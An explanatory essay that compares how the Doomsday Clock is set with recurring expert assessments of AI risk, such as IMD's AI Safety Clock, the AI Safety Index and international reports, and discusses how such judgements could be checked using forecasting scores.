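# What the Doomsday Clock suggests for yearly expert assessments of AI risk

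## How the Doomsday Clock is set, and what it would mean to check it

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself with its own technology. Midnight stands for a global catastrophe, and the closer the hands are to midnight, the greater a board of experts judges the danger to be. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit media organisation in Chicago, has published the Clock since 1947 and now announces its setting every January. The latest setting, from 27 January 2026, is 85 seconds to midnight, the closest the hands have ever been.

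The Doomsday Clock was originally concerned with nuclear war. The board that sets it now also considers climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. Other organisations have begun to issue recurring assessments of AI risk, one of them in the form of a clock. A reader who returns to any of these after a year will want to know whether the experts were right, and whether a new figure means the danger itself has changed. The Doomsday Clock has the longest record, so it is a good case for studying how hard those questions are to answer.

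### Who moves the hands

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Many of them had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Two years later the editors turned their newsletter into a magazine, and one of them, Hyman Goldsmith, asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. Langsdorf, whose husband was a Manhattan Project physicist, first considered using the symbol for uranium, but drew a clock after listening to the scientists argue about the bomb. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", according to the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), by Kennette Benedict, who had just retired as its executive director. The first setting was a page layout decision, not an estimate of risk, and every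 later setting is an adjustment from it.

For the next quarter of a century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, set the Clock himself. He was a scientist who spoke fluent Russian and was a leader in the international disarmament movement. He talked constantly with scientists and other experts inside and outside government, then decided where the hand should go and explained his thinking in the magazine. He first moved it in 1949, from seven minutes to midnight to three, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

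Rabinowitch died in 1973. Benedict says the Science and Security Board then took over setting the Clock, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock* (2022) repeats that account almost word for word. But according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page, the board was created in 2008, by a vote that split an older Board of Directors in two. Presumably the older board set the Clock in the years between.

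In April 2024 that page listed 18 people, including the climate scientists Inez Fung and Susan Solomon, the nuclear-policy scholar Scott Sagan, the microbiologist David Relman, and Jerry Brown, a former governor of California. None of the 18 biographies mentions research on AI, though Herb Lin's specialism, cyber policy, was about as close to it as anyone's. The chair was Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, and *Who Sets the Doomsday Clock?* (Strasser, 2026), a report for *Popular Mechanics*, still gives him that title. Board members also advise the Bulletin's editors and represent the organisation in the press, so they help to publicise their own judgement of the danger.

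The board meets twice a year, in June and November, and any change follows in January, according to CNN's *Running the 'Doomsday Clock' is a full-time job. Really*, a report on the 2018 setting. Before deciding, it consults the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, a larger advisory group that had 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and has eight now. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told CNN that the members come together to answer two questions:

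- Is humanity safer or at greater risk than it was a year ago?
- Is it safer or at greater risk than over the whole period, by then more than 70 years, in which the Bulletin has been asking?

Bronson described the discussion in more detail in a 2021 interview, republished in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026). The board's specialists come from different fields. In Bronson's example, an accomplished climate scientist probably knows very little about neurology. Somebody still has to compare the dangers of a warming ocean and a new missile, so the Bulletin has the experts debate one another, then asks them "to set aside all nuance" and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

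The time on the Clock is "a judgment", not the output of a computer fed with data, Bronson explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. The members do look at data, and Benedict's list includes the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, ocean acidity and the rate of sea level rise. It also includes softer evidence, such as whether governments keep the agreements they have signed. Benedict denied that the Clock is a forecasting tool and compared the work to a doctor's diagnosis, which draws on lab tests and conversations with the patient's family.

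The board's response to the war in Ukraine illustrates how much of its reasoning is unpublished. The board can move the hands at any time of year. When Russia invaded in February 2022, it left them at 100 seconds to midnight because, Bronson told The Walrus, it had already factored the rising tension into its previous decision. In January 2023 it moved them to 90 seconds, largely because of the war. Both decisions may have been sound, since the war could well have become more dangerous than the board expected. But the board had never published an estimate of the chance of an invasion, or of how an invasion would change the risk of nuclear war, so outsiders can't work out how far the 100-second setting already accounted for the war.

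### What the board publishes

Each January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes the clock's setting and a written statement of reasons. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) is typical. The board begins with nuclear weapons, citing three regional conflicts involving nuclear powers, an arms race, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic weapons that the United States and Russia deploy. It then discusses record levels of carbon dioxide and dangers from the life sciences, including "mirror life", synthetic cells built from mirror-image molecules that might escape natural controls on their growth. A separate paragraph on AI covers the unreliability of large language models, military uses, disinformation and the repeal of an American executive order on AI safety. The discussion of biology also mentions AI as a possible aid to designing pathogens.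 After a passage on the rise of autocracy, the board closes with actions for governments to take.

A reader can check many of the facts in the statement, but it does not show how the board gets from those facts to the clock's setting. The board publishes no formula and no weights for the different threats. It does not report a vote or the views of individual members, and it attaches no probability to midnight.

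The board moved the Clock four seconds in 2026, and there is no way to learn how many of those seconds were due to AI, or whether half the board wanted to move it 20 seconds. Bronson's two questions don't explain the size of the move either, because "worse than last year" determines only its direction. In 2025 the board moved the Clock one second, which the Bulletin asked readers to take as "an indication of extreme danger", and nothing the Bulletin has published explains why the board moved it one second for one bad year and four for the next.

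### The record since 1947

The table lists every change to the Clock's setting, with reasons condensed mainly from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' own timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

| Year | Time to midnight | Move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 min | – | Langsdorf's cover design |
| 1949 | 3 min | forward 4 min | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 min | forward 1 min | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
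| 1960 | 7 min | back 5 min | Superpowers avoid direct confrontation |
| 1963 | 12 min | back 5 min | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | 7 min | forward 5 min | Regional wars; French and Chinese weapons |
| 1969 | 10 min | back 3 min | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | 12 min | back 2 min | First US–Soviet arms limitation treaties |
| 1974 | 9 min | forward 3 min | India's first nuclear test |
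| 1980 | 7 min | forward 2 min | Deadlock in arms talks |
| 1981 | 4 min | forward 3 min | Afghanistan; harder US nuclear posture |
| 1984 | 3 min | forward 1 min | Near-total halt in US–Soviet dialogue |
| 1988 | 6 min | back 3 min | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1990 | 10 min | back 4 min | Fall of the Berlin Wall |
| 1991 | 17 min | back 7 min | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty |
| 1995 | 14 min | forward 3 min | Fading hopes of a peace dividend |
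| 1998 | 9 min | forward 5 min | Indian and Pakistani tests |
| 2002 | 7 min | forward 2 min | Loose nuclear material; US rejection of treaties |
| 2007 | 5 min | forward 2 min | North Korean test; Iran; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 min | back 1 min | Copenhagen climate talks; US–Russian arms talks |
| 2012 | 5 min | forward 1 min | Slow progress on weapons and climate |
| 2015 | 3 min | forward 2 min | Weapons modernisation; climate change |
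| 2017 | 2½ min | forward 30 s | US statements on nuclear weapons and climate |
| 2018 | 2 min | forward 30 s | Nuclear danger; climate change |
| 2020 | 100 s | forward 20 s | Collapse of arms control; information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 s | forward 10 s | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 s | forward 1 s | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 s | forward 4 s | Great-power rivalry; "failure of leadership" |

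That makes 27 moves, 19 forward and eight back. The Clock went forward seven times and back seven times up to and including 1991, and since then it has gone forward 12 times and back once, in 2010. Benedict wrote in 2015 that the Bulletin had moved the hand away from midnight "almost as often" as towards it, but by then it had moved the hand away eight times and towards midnight 13 times.

The way the time is announced has changed as well. The board used to move the hands every few years with little press attention, as the University of Chicago recounted in 2015, and Benedict set out to make more use of the Clock to reach the public. More than 2,000 media outlets covered the January 2015 announcement. The hands moved 20 times in the 68 years before that announcement, and seven times, mostly by small amounts, in the 12 years from 2015 to 2026. A board that holds a press conference every January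 has more occasions to move the hands than an editor who moved them when he saw reason to. The next announcement should come in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026).

### What it would mean to check a setting

People who study forecasting have worked out fairly precise ways to tell a good judge of risk from a bad one. They start with a resolvable question, which has a date and written criteria by which anyone can tell whether the event happened. The board comes close to supplying one in its 2026 statement, where it notes that the American administration may be thinking of resuming explosive nuclear tests. That could become the question "Will the US government announce that it has carried out an explosive nuclear test between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" On 1 January 2028, even people who disagree about most other things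 would agree on the answer. There is no date on which they could settle the claim "Humanity is at greater risk than last year" in the same way.

Once forecasters put probabilities on a set of resolvable questions, we can check their calibration and their discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, so about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other.

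Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same five events, and only the first happens. Ana knows that about one in five events of this kind occurs, so she gives each a 20% chance. Ben has looked into the cases, and he gives the first two a 50% chance and the other three 0%.

| Question | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (happened) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
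| 2 | 0 (did not) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | **0.16** | | **0.10** |

The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

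Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. One in five of Ana's 20% events happened, one in two of Ben's 50% events happened, and none of his 0% events did. Five questions are far too few to establish this about a real person, which would take many answers at each level of probability. But Ana's answers don't help anyone who wants to know which event to prepare for, because she gave the base rate, the overall frequency of such events, all five times. A forecaster who always does that will be calibrated, so only discrimination shows that Ben's forecasts are more informative than hers.

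Now add 40 percentage points to each of Ben's answers, so that he says 90% twice and 40% three times. He still ranks the questions in exactly the same order, so his discrimination is intact. His Brier score goes from 0.10 to 0.26, a good deal worse than Ana's. Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to separate the ingredients:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + difficulty of the questions

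Difficulty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The other two terms require grouping the questions by the probability the forecaster gave them. Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all the questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and the base rate, averaged the same way. Ana scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. Ben's original answers score 0 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.10, and his inflated ones score 0.16 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.26.

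The difficulty term matters a lot for rare events. If something happens one time in 100, a forecaster who says 1% every time will get a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any particular case. A score is therefore informative only when compared with the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

This arithmetic can't be applied to "85 seconds", because the setting is not a probability and the Bulletin gives no rule for turning it into one. We therefore can't subtract it from an outcome or check its calibration. Discrimination needs only an ordering, so in principle one could check whether worse events followed when the hands stood nearer midnight. But somebody would have to say beforehand which events count. The board has not done so, and midnight itself has never come.

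Settings are comparable if the same setting means the same level of risk in different years, or from different panels. Comparability is a weaker requirement than calibration. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is miscalibrated, but it still shows correctly whether its owner has gained weight since January. Calibrated probabilities of the same event are automatically comparable, because 10% means the same in every year. To make its settings comparable, a panel that publishes no probabilities must maintain a shared understanding of what each setting means.

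The board does seem to intend its settings to be comparable. Its second question calls for a comparison with the Clock's whole history, and Bronson told Esquire that when the hands reached two minutes in 2018, for the first time since 1953, "we thought things were as dangerous as they were in 1953". But the two settings may not be comparable, because by 2018 the board was also weighing climate change, which played no part in 1953. Different people have also chosen the same setting. Of the five times the Clock has stood at seven minutes, an artist chose the first for its looks, Rabinowitch chose the next two, in 1960 and 1968, and a committee chose the last two, in 1980 and 2002. The differences between settings are just as hard to interpret. The 1991 setting of seventeen minutes is exactly 12 times the current 85 seconds, but the Bulletin has never suggested that the world is 12 times as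 dangerous as it was then, or offered any other figure.

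## Recurring AI risk assessments and how much method each publishes

The AI Safety Clock closely copies the Doomsday Clock but covers only AI. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched it in September 2024 and has moved its hands four times since. Other bodies regularly report on AI risk without using a clock. A nonprofit grades the companies that build the most advanced models, two international panels review the research, and some of the companies report on the dangers of their own systems. Several of these bodies explain their methods more fully than the Bulletin does, but little of what they publish could be proved wrong by later events.

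### IMD's AI Safety Clock

When announcing the clock's first setting, IMD (2024) defined midnight as the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm to humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work, and IMD calls it uncontrolled if it acts without human oversight. Michael Wade, a professor of strategy who directs the school's Global Center for Digital and AI Transformation, created the clock. IMD credited the first setting to "a team of experts" at that centre but named only Wade.

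The table lists the settings and summarizes the reasons for them given in IMD (2025) and IMD (2026). An "agent" here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.

| Date | Time to midnight | Move | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 min | – | Rapid advances in language models; early signs of agents |
| December 2024 | 26 min | forward 3 min | First breakthroughs in agents; AI companies' ties to defence |
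| February 2025 | 24 min | forward 2 min | Cheap, powerful open models; US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 min | forward 4 min | GPT-5; businesses adopt agents; AI weapons |
| March 2026 | 18 min | forward 2 min | Agents go mainstream; humanoid robots; Pentagon AI strategy |

All four moves were forward, and the hands still stood at 18 minutes in September 2026.

IMD, the school behind the *AI Safety Clock*, divides the danger into three dimensions on the project's web page. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without people, and execution is how far it can act on the physical world, such as through robots, power grids or weapons. The team also considers laws and companies' safety policies, which could slow the clock's hands or move them back.

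IMD has not published scores for the three dimensions or a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule could matter more than any of the data. Suppose the team scored AI at 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution. The average is 63% of the maximum, which would put the hands of a one-hour dial at 22 minutes to midnight. But IMD also argues that even a very sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it can't carry out its plans, which is a reason to multiply the scores, so that a low one holds down the total. Multiplying them gives about 8%, or 55 minutes to midnight.

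IMD's clock runs only from 11pm to midnight, which is why IMD (2024) called a three-minute move "a major bump" in a December 2024 update. This gives the scale a starting point, which the Doomsday Clock lacks, and explains why Wade could write in TIME that the world was "about halfway there" at 29 minutes to midnight. On the same reading, 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way. But IMD has never described what the world looked like at 11pm, so it is hard to know what the 70% means.

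IMD calls the clock "a signal of trends" and not a prediction of dates or events. It would therefore reject extrapolating from the hands, which moved 11 minutes in the 18 months to March 2026 and at that pace would reach midnight around August 2028. It compares predicting uncontrolled AGI to betting on a lottery without being sure that a ticket exists, and it dismisses most published predictions of AGI as speculative opinion, including Elon Musk's and Geoffrey Hinton's probabilities of catastrophe. Wade's essay makes stronger claims, describing the setting as "a measure of just how close we are" and the warning as "based on hard data". A measure of closeness ought to tell us something about when the event will come or how probable it is. Because IMD rules that out, there is very little for anyone to check.

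The definition of the event has also changed. At launch, the event was the point where uncontrolled AGI could inflict significant harm. In Wade's essay, it was a tipping point where such a system could bring about "existential risks", and by September 2025 it was the moment when uncontrolled AGI "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests". A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week would be significant harm without threatening humanity's existence, so the points described by the first two definitions could be years apart. All three definitions depend on what AI *could* do. An explosion or an epidemic leaves evidence that it happened, but people might pass the point where a disaster became possible without noticing, or argue for years about whether they had passed it.

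### What goes into an IMD setting

IMD says its method relies mainly on a "proprietary dashboard", software that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, supplemented by desk research and expert opinion. It gave the same two counts in September 2024, in December 2024 and on the page it was still showing in September 2026. The top of that page puts the clock at 18 minutes, but the questions and answers still put it at 29. IMD said at launch that it expected to update its methodology regularly. It may have done so, but the public description has hardly changed. IMD also offers a white paper alongside the clock, which the paper's summary describes as an overview of AI developments between October 2025 and March 2026.

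IMD makes a sensible case for using several judges, saying that combining assessments from people with different expertise improves accuracy, especially when each person works independently. But it doesn't report how many people assess the risk, whether they do so separately, or how it combines their assessments. It also acknowledges that "few, if any, true experts exist" on the risks of AGI.

IMD's published reasons for moving the hands repeat, which suggests why a record of scores would help. In September 2025, when the hands moved four minutes, IMD wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March 2026, when they moved two more, it described the same change as the "most defining shift" of the previous six months. American deregulation appears even more often. IMD counted it as an expected danger in December 2024 and as a fact in February 2025.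 In March 2026 it cited President Trump's revocation of earlier AI safety orders, which he did on his first day in office, in January 2025, well before the period under review.

The same event may have moved the hands two or three times, though this isn't proven. Businesses surely used more agents in March 2026 than six months earlier, and the team may have allowed for what it had already included. If IMD published even a rough score for autonomy at each date, readers could see whether the score rose twice and by how much. Without one, they can't rule out double counting. The Bulletin created the same difficulty when it said it had already factored in the tension over Ukraine.

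IMD came closest to a checkable statement in March 2026, when it listed signals that might decide the next move. These included the appearance of fully autonomous agent systems that run continuously across organisations "with minimal human oversight", and frontier models (the most capable ones) planning further ahead or coordinating with other AI systems. IMD called these signals thresholds but set no level for any of them, so two people could look at the same company's agents and disagree about whether the oversight was minimal.

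Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* reported that Wade's position depended on funding from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of NEOM, the city Saudi Arabia is trying to build in the desert. IMD's 2024 and 2025 updates carried a notice that the views were the authors' own and not necessarily those of TONOMUS. The funding makes a private method harder to accept, because readers have to trust the team's independence as well as its arithmetic. It is no evidence that 18 minutes is too near midnight or too far from it, and it isn't obvious which way a technology company would want the hands to move.

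### AI in the 2026 Doomsday Clock statement

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published a longer text on AI, *Disruptive technologies*, alongside its January 2026 Clock setting. The text also covers missile defence, weapons in space and cuts to American research budgets. The board credits AI with several scientific advances, such as better predictions of how proteins fold and interact, before discussing its dangers.

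The board's most specific concern is nuclear weapons. It considers military uses such as logistics and planning fairly harmless, but sees command and control as a possible problem. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, had recently said that a human would always make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon, but that AI might conceivably be used in the systems that advise that human. The board replies that a person who relies too heavily on a system nobody can inspect may be a poor safeguard. It asks the United States, Russia and China to negotiate guidelines on military AI, especially in nuclear command.

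Its other large concern is information, where the board argues that deepfakes and machine-written propaganda make it harder for societies to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. AI thus mainly worsens the other dangers on the Clock, so its share of the setting would be hard to define even if the board published its weights. If an AI system helps somebody design a pathogen, the added risk belongs to both biology and AI, and the board would need a rule for dividing it.

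Neither the main statement nor the longer text discusses an AI system escaping human control, which is the entire subject of IMD's clock. The two clocks can therefore move in the same direction, partly because of AI, even though their boards are judging quite different risks. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear command would be a good reason for the Bulletin to turn its clock back but might have little effect on IMD's.

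### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a narrower subject and gives each leading company a letter grade for how responsibly it develops and releases AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, dated July 2026, covers nine companies, and the institute still listed it as the current edition in early December.

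The procedure is far more open than either clock's. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release and how well it protects whistleblowers. They group the indicators into six domains, from "current harms" to "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. A panel of seven reads the evidence and grades each domain from A to F. The institute names all seven, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance scholar Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, the founder of a youth advocacy group. It averages their grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, and publishes the evidence in long appendices.

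Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (C+). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

Two steps in the grading remain private. The reviewers apply "discretionary weights", so each of them decides how much an indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The average can therefore hide disagreement among the reviewers. A company would average 2.0 if all seven gave it a C, but also if three gave it an A, one a C and three an F.

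Small changes can also look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains and the domains count equally, OpenAI's score is based on 42 grades, and raising about three of them by one notch would have kept it at C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Those moves may well be real, but nobody outside the institute can judge how robust they are without the spread of individual grades.

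The institute tried to make its editions comparable by keeping 35 of the indicators from the winter edition. Cumming (2025) announced that edition, which covered eight companies, for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Both new indicators are in the "current harms" domain, where reviewers now consider military work and the handling of serious incidents. A change of grade in that domain may therefore reflect the new criteria, while the indicators in the other five domains are unchanged. This is an advantage over a clock whose inputs are unknown, although reviewers choose their own weights and can still change their minds about what matters.

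Some indicators measure a company's relations with the institute, such as whether it answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The five companies that returned the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or the answers may have supplied evidence of good practice that the companies that didn't respond also had but didn't show. Readers can't tell from the index which explanation is right.

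Outsiders can check and correct much of the evidence, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. Grades are not forecasts, but researchers could test how well they discriminate between companies by checking whether those with low grades later have more serious accidents than those with high grades. The test would have to use grades given before the accidents, because incidents now count towards the grade. Even a good result would not show how great the overall danger is, which the clocks are meant to indicate. Every company could rise from C to B while the danger grew, if the models' capabilities increased faster than the companies' precautions.

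### Two international reviews of the evidence

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries and several international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The second edition, published in February 2026, reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. It does not rate the overall danger or recommend policies.

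Readers can trace a claim in the report to the study behind it and judge whether the report describes that study fairly. The clocks give readers no such way to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. But the report's claims about the past are easier to correct than its claims about the future. Its 2026 edition treats it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply. That may be an honest account of what the experts know, but it is compatible with nearly anything that could happen, so nobody will be able to judge in 2030 whether it was right.

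The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Assembly appoints its 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and they serve in a personal capacity. Their main task is to write a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments. The summary is meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

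The Assembly allows no more than two panel members to share a nationality or an affiliation, and it requires all members to disclose conflicts of interest. These rules are sensible protections against a panel that represents one country or one company, but they do not make one year's summary comparable with the next. For that, the members would have to answer some of the same questions every year in the same terms. The Assembly did not ask them for a rating or for probabilities.

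### Companies' reports on their own models

AI companies know things about their systems that no outside panel does, but they also have an interest in how dangerous those systems appear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

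Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models. Its August 2026 report discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to make each one safe. In November, METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a review saying that the report understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment that month, METR, with access to internal Anthropic data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

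Here an outside body examined a published judgement about AI risk and found it too low within three months, which was possible because the judgement concerned something measurable. People can disagree about which tasks to use and how to draw the trend, but more data should bring them closer together because the dispute is about a rate. METR could not check the Doomsday Clock in the same way, because no data would show that its setting of 85 seconds should have been 70.

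The correction also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, the public can read METR's conclusion but can't repeat the work. Faster research is only one part of the danger, and METR's estimate doesn't measure how probable a catastrophe is or how much the acceleration has raised that probability.

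A regular assessment can include predictions. The investor Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, makes predictions every year and later grades them, and standing panels of forecasters assign probabilities to questions about AI. The six assessments below mostly give readers facts to check and a judgement to accept or reject instead.

| Assessment | Who judges | Question | Form of the answer | Public procedure | What could prove right or wrong |
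|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock, AI text | The Bulletin's Science and Security Board | How does AI add to the danger of global catastrophe? | Prose, with one setting for all threats | Written reasons; no weights | Individual facts |
| AI Safety Clock | A team at IMD | How close is uncontrolled AGI to being able to do serious harm? | Minutes to midnight on a one-hour dial | Three dimensions and a count of news sources; no scores or weights | Individual facts; the signals of March 2026, if IMD defined them |
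| AI Safety Index | Seven named reviewers | How responsibly does each company behave? | Letter grades and scores | Indicators, evidence and averaging; individual grades and weights private | Factual indicators; whether low grades precede accidents |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio | What does research show about AI's abilities and risks? | Prose review | Named authors and cited studies | Claims about the research |
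| UN scientific panel | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | What does research show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Yearly summary | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Claims about the research |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company, with METR as an outside reviewer | How dangerous are the company's own models? | Prose, partly redacted | Report and review; key data private | Measurable claims, such as the acceleration of research |

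## The case for expert judgement as a public warning

The people who run the Doomsday Clock don't see the lack of a formula as a fault. Kennette Benedict wrote the fullest defence of their approach in 2015, in answers to readers' questions, and her colleagues have added to it in interviews since. Two board members, Jon Wolfsthal and Sharon Squassoni, also defended the Clock in *The Method (or Madness) of Counting the Seconds to Doomsday*, a 2020 War on the Rocks debate held after the host remarked on Twitter that the exercise added little of value. Their opponents, Miles Pomper and Benjamin Friedman, work on nuclear proliferation and defence policy, so specialists disagree about the Clock, as the public does.

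### A diagnosis instead of a forecast

Readers had asked what expertise the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had in forecasting. Benedict replied that the Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and that the board studies past events and current trends. She wrote for the Bulletin that the board works like a doctor making a diagnosis, combining measurements such as warhead counts with things nobody can measure, such as the good faith of governments, to judge "what could happen if leaders and citizens don't take action".

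Eugene Rabinowitch, who set the Clock until 1973, similarly held that it should reflect basic changes in a continuous danger. A Clock that moved with every short-term rise or fall in that danger would not be much help.

This view makes sense of the Clock's best-known omission. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout. Benedict attributes this to how little people knew at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Afterwards the two governments installed a direct telephone line and signed a test ban treaty, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the hands back to 12 minutes. Missing the Cuban crisis would be a serious failure if the Clock were meant to show the danger of the moment, but the later move is easy to defend as a judgement about the underlying condition,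 because the telephone line and the treaty outlasted the crisis.

In January 2017 the board still said that it focused on long-term trends and that one person's words had not historically influenced the setting, in a statement quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017). But it moved the hands forward 30 seconds that month, and Donald Trump's rhetoric about expanding the American nuclear arsenal was among the most prominent reasons. The move may have been right, since a president's words can be an early sign of a lasting change. But the board has never explained how it tells a basic change from a temporary one.

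The comparison with a doctor has a weakness too. Doctors learn from seeing how patients respond to treatment, from colleagues' second opinions, and sometimes from an autopsy that shows the diagnosis was wrong. The board assesses only one world, and the catastrophe it warns about has never happened, so it gets very little feedback of this kind. Doctors also make forecasts, such as a patient's chance of a heart attack within ten years, and researchers can check how well calibrated those are. The analogy is a good argument for using evidence that nobody can quantify, but a poor argument for refusing to state a probability.

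### Risks with no frequencies to count

Nobody can calculate the odds of a nuclear war the way physicists can calculate the odds of a black hole passing nearby. Daniel Holz, the board's chair, studies black holes. In the podcast *Daniel Holz on X-Risk and the Doomsday Clock* (Frazier, Holz and Patja, 2024), he says that a nearby black hole would threaten civilisation, but that he doesn't spend much time on the risk because the calculated odds are very low.

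History is not much help either. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the hazard rate of nuclear war (the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before) were 0.1%, the world would have a 92% chance of getting through 80 years without one. If the rate were 1%, the chance would still be 45%. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower rate by only about two to one, even though the higher rate is ten times the lower.

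AI is harder still because the technology keeps changing. Holz says anyone who tried to extrapolate its progress five, ten or twenty years ago would probably have been completely wrong. He thinks that a few years before ChatGPT, many people would have said such a system was decades away.

These are strong reasons to distrust an exact probability of catastrophe, but they apply equally to an exact Clock setting, because the board doesn't gain any information by expressing its judgement in seconds. Experts who are very unsure can give a range, such as 0.1% to 1% a year, to show readers both how large they think the danger is and how little they know about it.

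People often ask the Bulletin why anyone should still worry when the world has survived for so long. Benedict answers that leaders have so far heeded warnings, negotiated treaties and opened lines of communication with their adversaries. If she is right, the years without a catastrophe don't count against the Clock, because a successful warning prevents the event it warns about. Deterrence or luck would have produced the same outcome, though, so those years aren't evidence that the Clock works.

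### Dangers that make each other worse

When readers asked whether nuclear weapons or climate change was the greater threat, Benedict wouldn't choose. She compared the question to "standing around in a burning house" and arguing over whether smoke or a falling timber is the better way to die. Her point was that the two dangers are connected. Building more nuclear reactors would cut carbon emissions, but it would also increase the world's supply of enriched uranium and plutonium, and with it the risk that more countries get nuclear weapons. Failing to cut emissions could make fresh water scarce and lead to wars in which someone uses a nuclear weapon.

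Holz makes the same connection between climate change, conflict and a nuclear exchange. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2020) adds information warfare, which it calls a "threat multiplier" for both nuclear and climate dangers.

Specialists working separately could miss how a risk in one field affects a risk in another. Suppose a nuclear expert thinks the chance of nuclear war is 1% in an ordinary year, but 5% in a year when two nuclear powers are fighting over water. A climate expert thinks there is a 10% chance of such a fight next year. Together they can work out that the chance of nuclear war next year is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. Alone, the nuclear expert might report 1%, and the climate expert might not mention nuclear war.

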